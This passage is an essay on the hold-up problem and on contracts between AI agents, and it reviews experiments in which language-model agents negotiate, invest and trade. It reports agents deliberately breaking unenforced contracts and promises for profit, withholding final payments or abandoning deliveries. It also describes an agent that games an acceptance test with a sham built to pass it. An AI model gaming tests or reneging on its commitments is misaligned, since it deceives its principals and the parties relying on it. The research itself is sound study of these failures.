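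A smart contract might provide the missing commitment. It is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that no single party controls) that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani (2019) argue that a smart contract can collect a penalty fixed in advance without a court's involvement, which matters because courts dislike these penalties. They expect some legal obstacles but think courts may accept the arrangement if sophisticated parties chose it beforehand. Both had consulted for a blockchain startup, although they state that this had no bearing on the question.

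The code has to penalise the right event. Suppose the buyer deposits money and forfeits it to a third party if it lets the option lapse. The buyer saves 14 by offering 1 instead of paying 15, whether or not the seller adapted the unit. A deposit below 14 therefore won't stop it from abandoning the option on an adapted unit, while one above 14 will make it buy a plain unit as well, which brings back the problem with the fixed price.

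Under a better rule, the buyer forfeits the deposit only if it obtains the unit some other way after the option lapses. If the deposit is more than 14, the buyer pays 15 for an adapted unit and declines a plain one, so the seller adapts. But the smart contract must then detect the later sale, and both parties would gain by hiding it. The seller could send a copy of the software over one channel and receive payment over another. The rule is easier to enforce if the software needs an access key that the smart contract issues.

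The parties must also be unable to cancel the code by mutual consent, since they would use that power to renegotiate. They then have no remedy if the price was a mistake or the code contains a bug.

### Paying when the work passes a test

The parties need these commitments only because the investment is not verifiable. Software is often easier to check than other specialised work, because a neutral party can run it on agreed inputs and compare the results with agreed outputs. Suppose the contract pays 15 if the unit passes such an acceptance test. The seller earns 7 by adapting the unit and about 1 by leaving it plain, so it adapts. The buyer cannot force the price down afterwards, because the seller can prove it is owed 15.

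The test must be hard to pass without doing the work. Suppose the seller could also pass with a sham that costs 2, such as a connector that contains the right answers for the test records and fails on everything else. The seller would earn 15 − 2 = 13 from the sham, compared with 7 from honest work. If the sham is worth no more to the buyer than a plain unit, the buyer loses at least 5, and would refuse to sign if it expected this.

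This can happen without the seller's principal intending it. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions that developers give an AI agent to an incomplete contract, because developers cannot specify everything they want or be sure what the agent is optimising. An agent that has learned to treat a passed test as success may build the sham without being told to.

An imperfect test can still deter cheating. If it catches a sham with probability *p* and the seller then gets nothing, the sham earns 15(1 − *p*) − 2 on average. Honest work earns 7 if it always passes, so it pays better when *p* is above 40%. If honest work fails one time in ten, the test must catch more than half of the shams. In general, the pass rate for honest work must exceed the pass rate for shams by more than the saving from cheating divided by the price, here 6/15. The test can therefore be weaker if the price is higher, but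 must be stronger if the sham is cheaper to produce.

A seller has a harder time cheating on a test that uses records it has not seen. But if the buyer chooses those records after delivery, it could pick impossible cases, declare a failure and offer a price of only 1. To avoid suspicion of this, the buyer can give the hidden records to a third party before the work starts and have that party run the test. Paying part of the price for each month in which the connector handles real orders correctly also makes it less profitable to build one that only passes the test, although the seller then waits longer for its money.

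The tester should not give the partner more information than the contract requires. *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) studies a buyer that invests to make a supplier's product more valuable to itself. Suppose a partner's data feed is worth 10 to a firm, and the firm could spend money on a project that may raise that value to 22. If the partner can see the result, it charges exactly what the feed is worth, so the firm gains nothing from the project and doesn't invest. If the partner can't see the result, it must choose between charging 10, which the firm will always pay, and charging 22, which the firm will pay only if the project succeeded. Charging 10 earns the partner more if the chance of success is below 10/22, or about 45%, and the firm then keeps the extra 12 when the project succeeds.

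Krähmer found that this privacy helps the investor when each further increase in the chance of success costs more than the last, but not when the cost rises at a constant rate. The result is theoretical, and secrecy about an outside offer did not affect investment in Sloof's experiment. Still, a tester that reports only a pass or a fail gives the partner less to use in the next negotiation than one that shares full usage logs.

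### Whether AI will make contracts complete

Better drafting might also reduce hold-up. An incomplete contract fails to cover some future situations or actions, or covers them in terms that no court can check. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) considers whether AI could remove most of these gaps. It relies on work by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who separate the cost of writing a contract from the cost of proving a breach.

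In their model, even a tiny drafting cost makes it best to leave a contract vague. The contract must distinguish each new level of performance, such as one between "good" and "very good", from all the others. The number of distinctions therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, while each new level adds less value than the one before. Costs of proof do not have this effect, because the parties pay to prove only what actually happens. If AI makes drafting almost free, contracts should become much more precise.

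Rinehart himself is doubtful, because it may be impossible to compute every contingency and a court may not be satisfied with an agent's logs or explanations. He also suspects that courts would reject contracts drafted by two agents, because US states forbid anyone but a lawyer to draft legal documents for others. This last objection is the weakest, since Rinehart accepts that parties may draft their own contracts, and the cases he mentions concern LegalZoom, which provides legal documents to the public.

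His point about evidence matters most for hold-up. The buyer and seller in the example can already describe the adaptation in full, and a more detailed description would not help a court find out whether the seller had done it. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry's result applies when proof is costly, but in this example no proof exists.

AI is more likely to help by creating evidence, since an agent can write and run thousands of test cases that would take people weeks. In the retailer's pipeline, the tests could check the conversion of field names and codes. The quality of the approval rules and tuned instructions may become clear only after months of use, so a builder has more reason to protect those parts with an option the retailer can exercise after trying them.

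## Testing contract terms on the agents that will use them

The predictions for each contract assume that both parties care only about their own profit and expect the same of each other. People often don't behave this way, so experiments on people may be a poor guide to what AI agents will do under the same contract. A firm can find out what the agents will do by having them play out the deal before it signs.

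### What people did under the four contracts

Hoppe and Schmitz recruited 960 participants. Some of them played the adaptation game in pairs, once each and for money. A pair counts as investing if both parties took part and the seller adapted the unit.

| Contract | Prediction | Pairs that invested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No investment | 22 of 53 | 41.5% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No investment | 15 of 64 | 23.4% |
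| Option at 15, no renegotiation | Investment | 50 of 55 | 90.9% |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | No investment | 43 of 64 | 67.2% |

Many people were more cooperative than the theory predicts. A third of the sellers in the 46 pairs that signed the fixed-price contract paid 8 to adapt a unit that would have sold for 15 anyway.

The result for the renegotiable option is the hardest to explain. The buyer could let the option lapse and offer 1, just as it could with no contract, yet investment was 26 percentage points higher. Fairness alone does not explain the difference, because the payoffs are the same in both cases, so a buyer who cares about the seller's payoff should care equally in each. Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that the contract had changed what each side felt entitled to.

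### How a contract can create a sense of entitlement

They took this idea from Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), which distinguishes following the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from following its spirit, which a court cannot. For example, a court can establish that a caterer supplied a wedding cake, but not that the cake was good. Hart and Moore assume that people willingly follow the spirit of a contract if they get what they feel entitled to, and otherwise hold back, which is called "shading".

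In the model, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. Suppose a contract lets the buyer choose any price from 9 to 15, and the buyer chooses 9. The seller feels shortchanged by 6 and retaliates by shading its performance until the buyer has lost 6θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly people retaliate. If θ is one half, the buyer loses 3. A contract with a single price avoids this loss, but the parties then cannot adjust the price when circumstances change.

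The same reasoning could explain the renegotiable option. A seller who has signed a contract that mentions 15 may refuse an offer of 1 for an adapted unit. Refusing costs the seller only 1 but costs the buyer a profit of 21. A buyer who expects a refusal will therefore offer more, and a seller who anticipates this has a reason to adapt. This explanation goes beyond the original theory, since Hart and Moore assumed that courts could verify any investment and that a party could shade only if trade went ahead. They also acknowledged that no single experiment supported their exact assumptions.

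*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) describes an experiment in which buyers chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible contract with a range of prices, from which the buyer would pick later. Sellers competed for each contract in an auction, which set the rigid contract's price or the bottom of the flexible contract's range. The product was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 more to produce, so a seller interested only in money would never supply it.

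When production costs turned out to be low, sellers supplied normal quality under 94% of rigid contracts but only 75% of flexible ones, even though flexible contracts paid them more on average (about 51, compared with 41). Sellers tolerated a low price if the contract allowed no other, but when a buyer could have paid more, some sellers punished the buyer by supplying lower quality.

In another treatment, a random device set the terms instead of an auction, and many more sellers shaded under rigid contracts. Fehr and colleagues concluded that people accept contract terms as fair when competition has produced them. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, point out that the random device also removed the parties' voluntary agreement, so the increase in shading could be due to the loss of either competition or agreement.

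Bartling and Schmidt's own experiment is closer to hold-up because the parties could renegotiate. A seller could ask for a higher price to move a delivery to the day the buyer needed it. Some pairs had signed a contract at the start, while others had no contract but would get the same payoffs if talks failed. Sellers with a contract asked for 45% smaller price increases, and buyers with a contract were more likely to refuse an increase of a given size. Prior competition did not strengthen the effect. Signing a contract can therefore restrain later demands between people even when it doesn't change what either side gets if talks fail.

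### Playing the contract games

An AI agent may have no such sense of entitlement. Yao and colleagues tested this in four steps that a firm can copy. They had agents play the deal under each contract, probed decisions that never came up in play, varied the prompts and changed the numbers. They published all their prompts and parameters.

The main games used Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol, made by OpenAI. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to another copy of itself. Each agent received all the rules and an instruction to maximise its principal's profit. It gave a reason of up to 40 words for each decision. It saw the other agent's moves but not the reasons for them, and it did not know which model it was dealing with.

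Yao and colleagues placed the same game in 96 business settings, such as fitting a seawater treatment unit to one aquarium's tanks. They used two wordings of the instructions, and in half of the settings they tripled every amount. An agent that reacted to the business details or the size of the sums rather than the contract would have behaved differently from one setting to the next.

Besides the four contracts, the experiment included a control with no contract, where the instructions described 15 as a commonly quoted but non-binding price. If agents had invested under the renegotiable option, this control would have helped show whether the contract itself or only the number in it led them to invest.

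The sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the option that ruled out renegotiation. They never adapted it in the 864 games with no contract, the quoted price or the renegotiable option. Every buyer refused to sign under the fixed price. The renegotiable option made no difference among these agents, although it had been associated with a large increase in investment among people.

Some of the gap between the agents and Hoppe and Schmitz's participants may come from the setting, since the participants played in a laboratory, with their own incentives and a different interface. But the gap is very large, and it runs in both directions. The agents invested less than people wherever theory predicts no investment, and more than people under the one contract that should work (100% compared with 90.9%).

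Yao and colleagues also asked the agents what they expected, which takes little extra work in any such test. On average, buyers put the chance that the seller would adapt at 99% under the option without renegotiation and at 5% or less in each of the other conditions. Sellers expected adaptation to raise their revenue by 15 under that option and by less than 0.3 under no contract, the quoted price or the renegotiable option. The sellers who left the unit plain therefore understood the question and expected to lose money by adapting it.

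### Probing decisions that play never reaches

Those expectations could still have been wrong. No seller had adapted a unit without the protection of the stricter option, so there was no evidence from the games of what a buyer would pay for one. If buyers would have paid 15, the sellers were too pessimistic, and a firm could solve the problem by telling its agent that buyers would pay that much.

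The second step is to put agents into the situations that are missing. Yao and colleagues gave new buyer agents the usual instructions and told them either that the seller had adapted the unit or that it had not. None of these buyers offered more than 1, even for an adapted unit worth 22 to them, and none used the renegotiable option to buy at 15.

An agent that has already agreed to a deal may behave differently from a new one, so Yao and colleagues ran a further test in which the two agents first entered the deal or signed the contract. They then continued two copies of the buyer's conversation, telling one that the seller had adapted and the other that it had not. Sol buyers still offered 0 or 1. Opus buyers were sometimes more generous, offering at least the cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases with no contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option.

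A seller needs more than that, because it compares the price of an adapted unit with the price of a plain one. The difference covered the cost of adapting in only 9 of the 64 cases without a contract and 1 of the 64 with the renegotiable option. Generous offers were rarer after the agents had signed, the opposite of what the entitlement theory would suggest, although the numbers are small.

These buyers paid far too little extra for adapted units to make adaptation worthwhile. Suppose a share *q* of buyers would pay 15 for an adapted unit, the rest would pay 1, and all would pay 1 for a plain unit. Adapting then raises the seller's expected revenue by 14*q*, which exceeds the cost of 8 only if *q* is above 57%. Opus buyers paid enough extra in 14% of cases at best. The average extra payment across all cases was at most 1.43 for either model under either condition.

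If the entitlement theory is right, sellers should also refuse insulting offers. Yao and colleagues told new seller agents that they had already adapted the unit and that the buyer was offering either 1 or half the cost of the work. All 768 accepted, whether or not they had signed a contract that mentioned 15. In explaining their decisions, they treated the cost as sunk and compared accepting with refusing. One Opus seller noted that this was a one-time deal, so "rejecting buys no future leverage".

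This result matters as much to a builder as the buyers' low offers, because an agent that will accept anything above zero gives the other side no reason to offer more. A principal might instruct its agent to refuse offers below cost, but that helps only if the buyer learns of the instruction and believes it. Yao and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

### Varying the prompts

Agents can be sensitive to how a task is worded. For example, the instruction to maximise profit might have produced the result by itself, or the rules might have made the answer obvious by listing every payoff. The third step is to change these features and see whether the decisions change.

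Yao and colleagues first removed the instruction to maximise profit, and the sellers' investment did not change in any setting. They then rewrote the rules in ordinary business language, with no payoff formulas and with the contract already signed. In half of these games, no prompt mentioned profit. The researchers still had to tell the agents that the cost was sunk and that nobody else wanted the unit, because these facts create the hold-up problem.

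In other variants, Yao and colleagues removed the sentence that called the deal a one-off, asked for decisions without written reasons, and had the agents act through software tools instead of written replies. They also had Opus play against itself and Sol play against a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Variant | Sellers that adapted under the option without renegotiation | Sellers that adapted with no contract, a quoted price or a renegotiable option |
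|---|---|---|
| Main games | 288 of 288 | 0 of 864 |
| DeepSeek against Sol | 192 of 192 | 1 of 576 |
| Opus against itself | 96 of 96 | 0 of 192 |
| Repeated runs of the same games | 60 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| With and without the profit instruction | 384 of 384 | 0 of 768 |
| Plain-language rules | 384 of 384 | 0 of 768 |
| No written reasons | 192 of 192 | 0 of 384 |
| Software tools and written replies | 128 of 128 | 0 of 256 |
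| With the one-off sentence | 320 of 320 | 1 of 640 |
| Without the one-off sentence | 320 of 320 | 0 of 640 |

Some variants left out the quoted price. In 14 of the games in the last column, one party declined to take part, so 5,194 sellers reached the decision. Only two of them adapted, and both lost money. A DeepSeek seller with no contract expected the buyer to pay the full 22, and an Opus seller with a renegotiable option expected the buyer to use it. Both buyers made the usual minimal offer.

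One variant produced a faint sign of entitlement. When Opus sellers gave no written reasons, they refused offers of 0 in 21 of 65 cases under the renegotiable option, but in only 2 of 96 cases without a contract. Refusing 0 costs a seller nothing, and a buyer can overcome the refusal by offering 1, so these refusals did not help anyone recover the cost of adapting. The result suggests that asking an agent to explain itself can change its behaviour, so a test should use the same reply format as the actual transaction.

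In all these variants, every agent acted as its principal's sales or procurement agent, even when the prompt did not mention profit. An agent with a broader task, such as looking after a long-term supplier, might behave differently. Removing the sentence that described the deal as one-off does not test this, because the agents still played a single round and had no later deal to protect.

### Changing the numbers

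An agent can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In the original game, the option price of 15 is above both the cost of adapting (8) and the value of a plain unit (10). A seller would adapt if it looked only at the cost, if it looked only at the plain unit's value, or if it had learned from its training data that options protect investment. All three approaches would go wrong in a deal with different numbers.

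The fourth step is to choose numbers for which these shortcuts fail. Yao and colleagues drew 32 new sets of costs and values and paired each set with several option prices. The table shows two of the sets and the seller's profit, in thousands of dollars, when the option rules out renegotiation.

| Cost of adapting | Value of plain unit | Value of adapted unit | Option price | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it does not |
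|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 42 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 14 | 42 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 14 | 42 | 44 | −8 | 0 |
| 30 | 17 | 63 | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| 30 | 17 | 63 | 21 | −9 | 0 |

Adapting lowers the seller's profit at prices of 10, 44 and 21. The price of 10 is below the value of a plain unit, 44 is above the value of an adapted one, and 21 is below the cost.

With the new numbers, every seller adapted when the price made adapting profitable. Of the 185 sellers that faced a price at which adapting would lower their profit, 184 did not adapt. The exception was an Opus seller whose price was too high for any buyer to accept. It expected the two sides to renegotiate, although the contract ruled out a sale at any other price.

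The first version of this test had a gap that others could easily repeat. Sol sellers refused to sign the contract when the price was below cost, so they never had to decide whether to adapt. Only nine games tested that decision, all with Opus as the seller. Yao and colleagues then reran the test with the same numbers and the contract already signed, and none of the 32 sellers of either model adapted when the price was below cost.

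They also varied the fixed price. Buyers signed whenever it was below the value of a plain unit and refused whenever it was above. No seller adapted after signing.

### Letting the seller name the price

One remaining explanation was that these sellers never invest unless a contract fixes a price in advance. To test this, Yao and colleagues let the seller make the final offer, which in theory makes adaptation worthwhile without a contract and unprofitable under the renegotiable option.

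All 192 sellers without a contract adapted. They asked for 21 or 22, and every buyer accepted. None of the 192 sellers with the renegotiable option adapted, because the buyer could have bought an adapted unit at 15. They offered the plain unit at 9 or 10 instead, and every buyer accepted.

The renegotiable option therefore reduced the seller's profit from about 14 to about 10 without helping the buyer, who earned 0 or 1 either way.

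### Fitting the test to another deal

The results concern one game, so a firm can learn more by running the four steps on its own deal, using its own estimates and the models, instructions and tools it plans to deploy. It cannot control the partner's agent, so it is safer to try several models and sets of instructions on the other side. Yao and colleagues paired agents only with other agents, so a firm whose partner will use human negotiators cannot assume that either set of results applies.

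Trying new wordings and new numbers is likely to reveal more than repeating each game many times, at least with models as consistent as those Yao and colleagues tested. When they ran four of the settings five more times, the decisions to sign, adapt, buy and accept were the same every time. In their larger test with and without the one-off sentence, repeated runs produced the same adaptation decision in 383 of 384 combinations.

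The test should also let agents do whatever the real agents will be able to do. In the study, the agents could not send each other free-form messages, and renegotiation consisted of one final offer. Real agents may haggle over many rounds, make promises or explain their costs. Yao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which promises and threats reduced hold-up between people, so a firm should not assume that its agents will invest as little as those in the study once they can talk.

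When the study ruled out renegotiation of the option, it did so by allowing no other sale in the game. A more realistic test would put in place the deposit or access key that the contract relies on, then let the agents attempt a second deal after the option lapses. If they find a way around the safeguard, the firm learns this before spending anything on the work.

An option that stays open during renegotiation is also worth testing this way, because the protection it gives depends on what each side expects the other to do. A firm could tell new buyer agents that the unit has been adapted and the option is still open, then count how many hold out for a lower price.

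## Getting agents to keep the contracts they sign

A contract protects a builder only if the partner carries it out, and a real partner can sign, take delivery and then not pay. This couldn't happen in the games that Yao and colleagues ran, because the rules enforced every contract, so a buyer that used its option to buy at 15 always paid 15.

Two studies from 2026 let AI agents break their agreements. In both, one side has to pay or deliver first and rely on the other to do its part later, as the investing side does in a hold-up problem. Neither study uses a pure hold-up game, because no agent sinks a large cost into work for one partner and then renegotiates the price.

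### A supply contract that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, by Sajja and colleagues, introduces ContractSim, which simulates an eleven-week contract between a customer and a caterer. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even-numbered weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, part of each order goes missing and stored ingredients spoil. After signing, the two sides cannot talk, renegotiate or claim refunds. If one breaks the contract, the other can only stop paying or delivering.

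Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol first negotiated contracts in ordinary language. Every pairing of the three negotiated three times in each of six versions of the game, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. No contract included a clause for handling shortfalls, such as a deduction from the next payment.

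Bad contracts are hard to keep, so Sajja and colleagues tested performance separately, on 180 contracts that they generated themselves. Each model carried these out as customer and as caterer, against three programs that served as rational baselines:

- The unconditional complier keeps the contract whatever its partner does, and earns as much as it can within the terms.
- The exploiter pays or delivers nothing from the start. This is the most profitable reply to a customer that always pays.
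- The conditional complier keeps the contract until its partner breaks it, then stops for good.

There were 4,860 games in total, including games between the programs for comparison. The table shows how the models did against the conditional complier, a partner that never cheats first. A breach counts as unprovoked if the partner had not already broken the contract. The customer's payoff, in dollars, is its remaining money plus the value of the food.

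| Agent | Unprovoked breach as customer | Payoff as customer | Unprovoked breach as caterer | Profit as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% of games | 347.1 | 41.7% of games | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 355.8 | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 366.1 | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 343.8 | 2.8% | 49.0 |

### Why the last payment goes missing

As a customer, Sol broke the contract in 90% of games but still met its obligations in 83% of weeks, or about five payments out of six. It typically withheld the last payment, due in week 11 after the final delivery. By then the caterer has nothing left to withhold, so a customer that cares only about its own payoff keeps the money. The buyer in the adaptation example offers 1 for the same reason.

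Caterers had the opposite temptation when the customer paid early. In one of the contracts, the customer owes $180 for five equal deliveries. By week 3, it has paid $130 but received only one delivery. The ingredients for each delivery cost about $24 at average prices, even if none go missing. The four remaining deliveries would cost the caterer about $96 and bring in $50, so it gains about $46 by stopping. Sajja and colleagues describe an Opus caterer that reasoned this way. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately broke the contract.

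Some breaches were accidents. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning where it was usable and classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. Most of the caterers' other breaches were planning failures, such as running out of cash or ingredients. A penalty can deter an agent from breaking a contract for profit, but an agent that plans badly needs a larger reserve or a clause that allows late delivery.

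The models were better at protecting themselves. When the partner broke the contract first, the models stopped performing in at least 89.5% of games. Opus was sometimes slow to stop, and as a caterer it lost $19.60 on average to customers that never paid. A builder should check that its agent will stop work when payments stop.

### Easier contracts and stricter instructions

Difficulty was not the main reason the agents broke these contracts. In the versions with random prices and losses, a careful caterer had about a 55% to 95% chance of meeting every obligation, depending on the contract. Unprovoked breach was common across this range, and also when the contract let the caterer substitute dishes, make up a shortfall later or accept a lower payment.

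Changing the agents' instructions had a much larger effect. Sajja and colleagues had originally prompted the agents to maximise their own payoff. They added either an instruction not to break the contract unprovoked or a statement that the game was repeated and the agent might lose future contracts if it breached. The rate of unprovoked breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

With both additions, the agents behaved well but earned less. Customers' payoffs fell towards the conditional complier's, so they lost most of what they had gained by cheating. Caterers' profits fell well below the conditional complier's, perhaps because they bought too many spare ingredients to be sure of delivering.

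A builder can put such an instruction in its own agent's prompt but not in the partner agent's, whose principal earns more by leaving it out. The results from the statement about future contracts are also weak evidence of how agents would behave in real repeated dealing, because the agents only read that there would be more games.

Sajja and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to keep a contract that nobody enforces. A partner that foresees a breach will refuse to sign, so an agent that can bind itself to a plan does best by planning to comply. They acknowledge that this argument does not cover smaller breaches. Suppose the buyer in the adaptation example agrees to pay 15 and the seller expects it to withhold 5. The seller would still make 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 1 on a plain unit without a contract, so it signs anyway, and the buyer loses nothing by being known to underpay.

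### Promises, code and a judge

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, by Wyse and colleagues, compares ways of enforcing an agreement. Its test, CT-Bench, is a game in which two agents cross a four-by-four board. An agent gives up a chip of the same colour as each square it enters, but one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent that reaches the far corner scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

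On the mutually dependent boards, neither agent can reach its destination without two chips from the other. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but either can then refuse, so an agent that supplies chips first may get nothing back. Without a contract, agents broke an average of 32% of these promises across all boards, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which tests public promises in one-shot games, also reports that frontier models readily break them out of self-interest.

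In some games, the agents could first negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for.

| Arrangement | What happened when an agent moved | Mutually dependent games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | The partner decided whether to keep its promise | 61% |
| Contract enforced by code | A program transferred the chip if the square was on a list that both agents had approved | 79% |
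| Contract read by a judge | A language model reread the whole negotiation and decided whether it covered the move | 46% |

The judge did not obviously cause the poor result in the last row. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors in 1,155 moves that it approved, and in all three it had confused one square with another nearby. But they did not report how often it wrongly refused a move, so its full error rate is unknown.

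The code and natural-language contracts were about equally generous, with agents using each kind for about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per agent. Each agent needed two, so they had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. Agents with a code contract proposed 3.0 exchanges of promises per game and accepted 1.4, while agents with a natural-language contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When agents declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural language and 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the natural-language contract made agents think they had already secured what they needed.

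The same mistake is easy to make with an integration contract. An agent that has agreed on "full access" to a partner's data may not notice that it also needs a test account. Listing the exact permissions makes the omission easier to see.

### Who gains when one side is stronger

On other boards, one agent could finish alone and the other needed help. The code contract raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Stronger agents often failed to use their advantage, and about half of these contracts gave both sides the same number of squares.

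The terms were less equal when the agents bargained over points instead of squares. In 39% of these contracts, only one side received anything from the other. The stronger agent also did better when it could see how much its partner needed it. With GPT-4.1, it gained a net 12.9 points when each side could see the other's position and 5.1 when neither could. A builder that depends on one partner therefore has much to gain from enforceable terms, and good reason not to reveal its dependence while negotiating them.

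Contracts helped most against a partner that broke its promises. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. When Qwen moved first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises. It used GPT-4.1's help to finish, then refused to help in return. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points without a contract and 48.5 with one enforced by code. Qwen's score also rose, from 51.5 to 65.2, because a contract that binds both sides leads to more useful exchanges.

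The six models in CT-Bench date from 2025, and in the main experiment each played only against itself. Newer agents may be better at noticing what a contract leaves out, which would narrow the gap between contracts written in code and those in natural language. The advantage of enforcement over promises probably depends less on the model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models on four games that reward cheating. All of them cheated when they played a game once without safeguards. Binding contracts and neutral mediators restored cooperation more effectively than repeated play or reputation.

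### Choosing when to pay

The order of payments determines who can gain by stopping. In the retailer's pipeline example, the builder is due $85,000 for work that costs it $75,000, and once the pipeline exists, the builder will carry on at any price above $59,000. Suppose the retailer pays a first instalment when the pipeline passes its test and the rest in monthly payments.

A first instalment of 16 protects the builder from a loss. Even if the retailer later pushes the remaining payments down to 59, the builder receives 16 + 59 = 75, which just covers its costs.

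A first instalment above 26 creates the opposite problem. Less than 59 of the original price would remain, so the builder would do better to abandon the pipeline and reuse its parts elsewhere. An instalment between 16 and 26 avoids both problems.

Monthly payments also limit what either side can gain by breaking the contract at the end. With a first instalment of 16, each later payment is about 1.9, so a retailer that skips the last one gains little. In theory, even that small gain could undo the arrangement. A builder that expects no payment for the last month won't maintain the pipeline that month, which gives the retailer less reason to pay for the month before, and so on back to the start. The agents in ContractSim rarely carried this reasoning that far, since even Sol usually made the earlier payments.

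The order of payments cannot guarantee that the retailer pays the first instalment. Once the builder has finished the pipeline, the retailer can withhold the 16 and insist that the builder accept less.

### Holding the money in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller meets an agreed condition. *TessPay* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, because a client that pays before the work starts has to trust the agent to do it properly. Some agents already use escrow on the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system through which agents hire each other. The client's money goes into a shared escrow program. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the program later pays the provider, after deducting fees for the platform and an evaluator.

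Escrow ensures that the money exists and that the buyer can't simply keep it, but someone still has to decide when to release it. Suppose the buyer in the adaptation example deposits 15 and then refuses to approve the seller's work.

| What happens to the deposit | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to the buyer, which then offers 1 | −7 | 1 |
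| It goes to the seller | 7 | 15 |
| It goes to the seller only if the unit passes a neutral test | 7 | 1 |

The seller adapts the unit only in the last case. Escrow changes nothing if the deposit returns to the buyer, and it works like a fixed price if the deposit goes to the seller automatically. Some systems release the money only when both sides confirm that the deal is complete, but a buyer that makes the final offer could demand 14 of the 15 back in return for its confirmation.

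A partner can also block a fair test. Testing a connector may require access to the partner's system, and the partner could refuse access until the deadline passes and the money is returned. The contract can prevent this by counting a refusal as a passed test, or by having the tester keep a working copy of the partner's interface.

Fees and tied-up money also limit the use of escrow. In the adaptation example, costs above 4 would use up the joint gain. The retailer could save money by depositing only the first instalment for the pipeline, since the builder can stop work if a monthly payment doesn't arrive.

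Holding the fee in escrow does not cover other losses, and an agent that handles its client's money, for example, could lose far more than it charges. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a system for such jobs in which an underwriter can insure the client for a premium and may require the agent to lock up collateral first. This protects the client, but the builder's risk is that its partner withdraws halfway through. A deposit helps with that only if it covers part-finished work.

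### Executing the contract automatically

A program can enforce a contract without waiting for either side to act. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that arranges a trip. The agent may spend at most $2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher and disclose information only to the consulate. Before each action, it must prove mathematically that the action stays within these limits, and a small program checks the proof. If the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained the visa, the program releases the money in escrow without anyone's approval. If the deadline comes first, the client gets a refund.

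Holding payments in escrow until delivery would prevent most of the cheating in ContractSim. A customer could not withhold the last payment, because the money would already be set aside and the final delivery would release it.

The contract must define success precisely enough for a program to check. A program can check a list of field names or a limit on response time, but not whether the work "fits the retailer's approval process". It also enforces a mistaken condition as strictly as a correct one. *RAILS* (2026) notes that an agent can make a valid payment to an honest seller, receive exactly what it asked for and still harm its user because it asked for the wrong thing.

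Automatic penalties work only if the party at fault can pay. In CT-Bench, an agent that had run out of the chips it owed lost all its points. A further fine does little to deter a firm with an empty account, so the builder needs the deposit before starting work.

An alternative is for a neutral program to carry out both sides of the exchange. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 agents bartered goods. They compared eight arrangements, including contracts with a fixed penalty for breach and a mediator that could complete trades for the agents. The mediator worked best, and the most effective attack on it reduced honest agents' gains by only 13.3%. A mediator could also hold finished code and payment and release them together. But the simulated agents could trade their goods with several partners,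 whereas a builder that depends on one buyer may have to accept a lower price before the exchange.

### Leaving disputes to a judge

A third-party judge can rule on terms that are too vague for a program to enforce. A language model can fill this role cheaply and decide in minutes, far sooner than a court.

The judge in CT-Bench had the easy task of deciding whether an agreement covered a particular square, but disputes about software can involve months of records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared language models with human reviewers on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models' answers closely matched the reviewers' on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read. The models had more trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracing its actions through a long log.

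Asking the judge the same question twice is a poor check on its fairness. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites research in which judge models repeated their verdicts very consistently but were systematically biased. Known biases include scoring longer answers and the model's own output too highly. The parties should therefore avoid a judge built on the same model as either side's agent, and test it beforehand on sample disputes with known answers.

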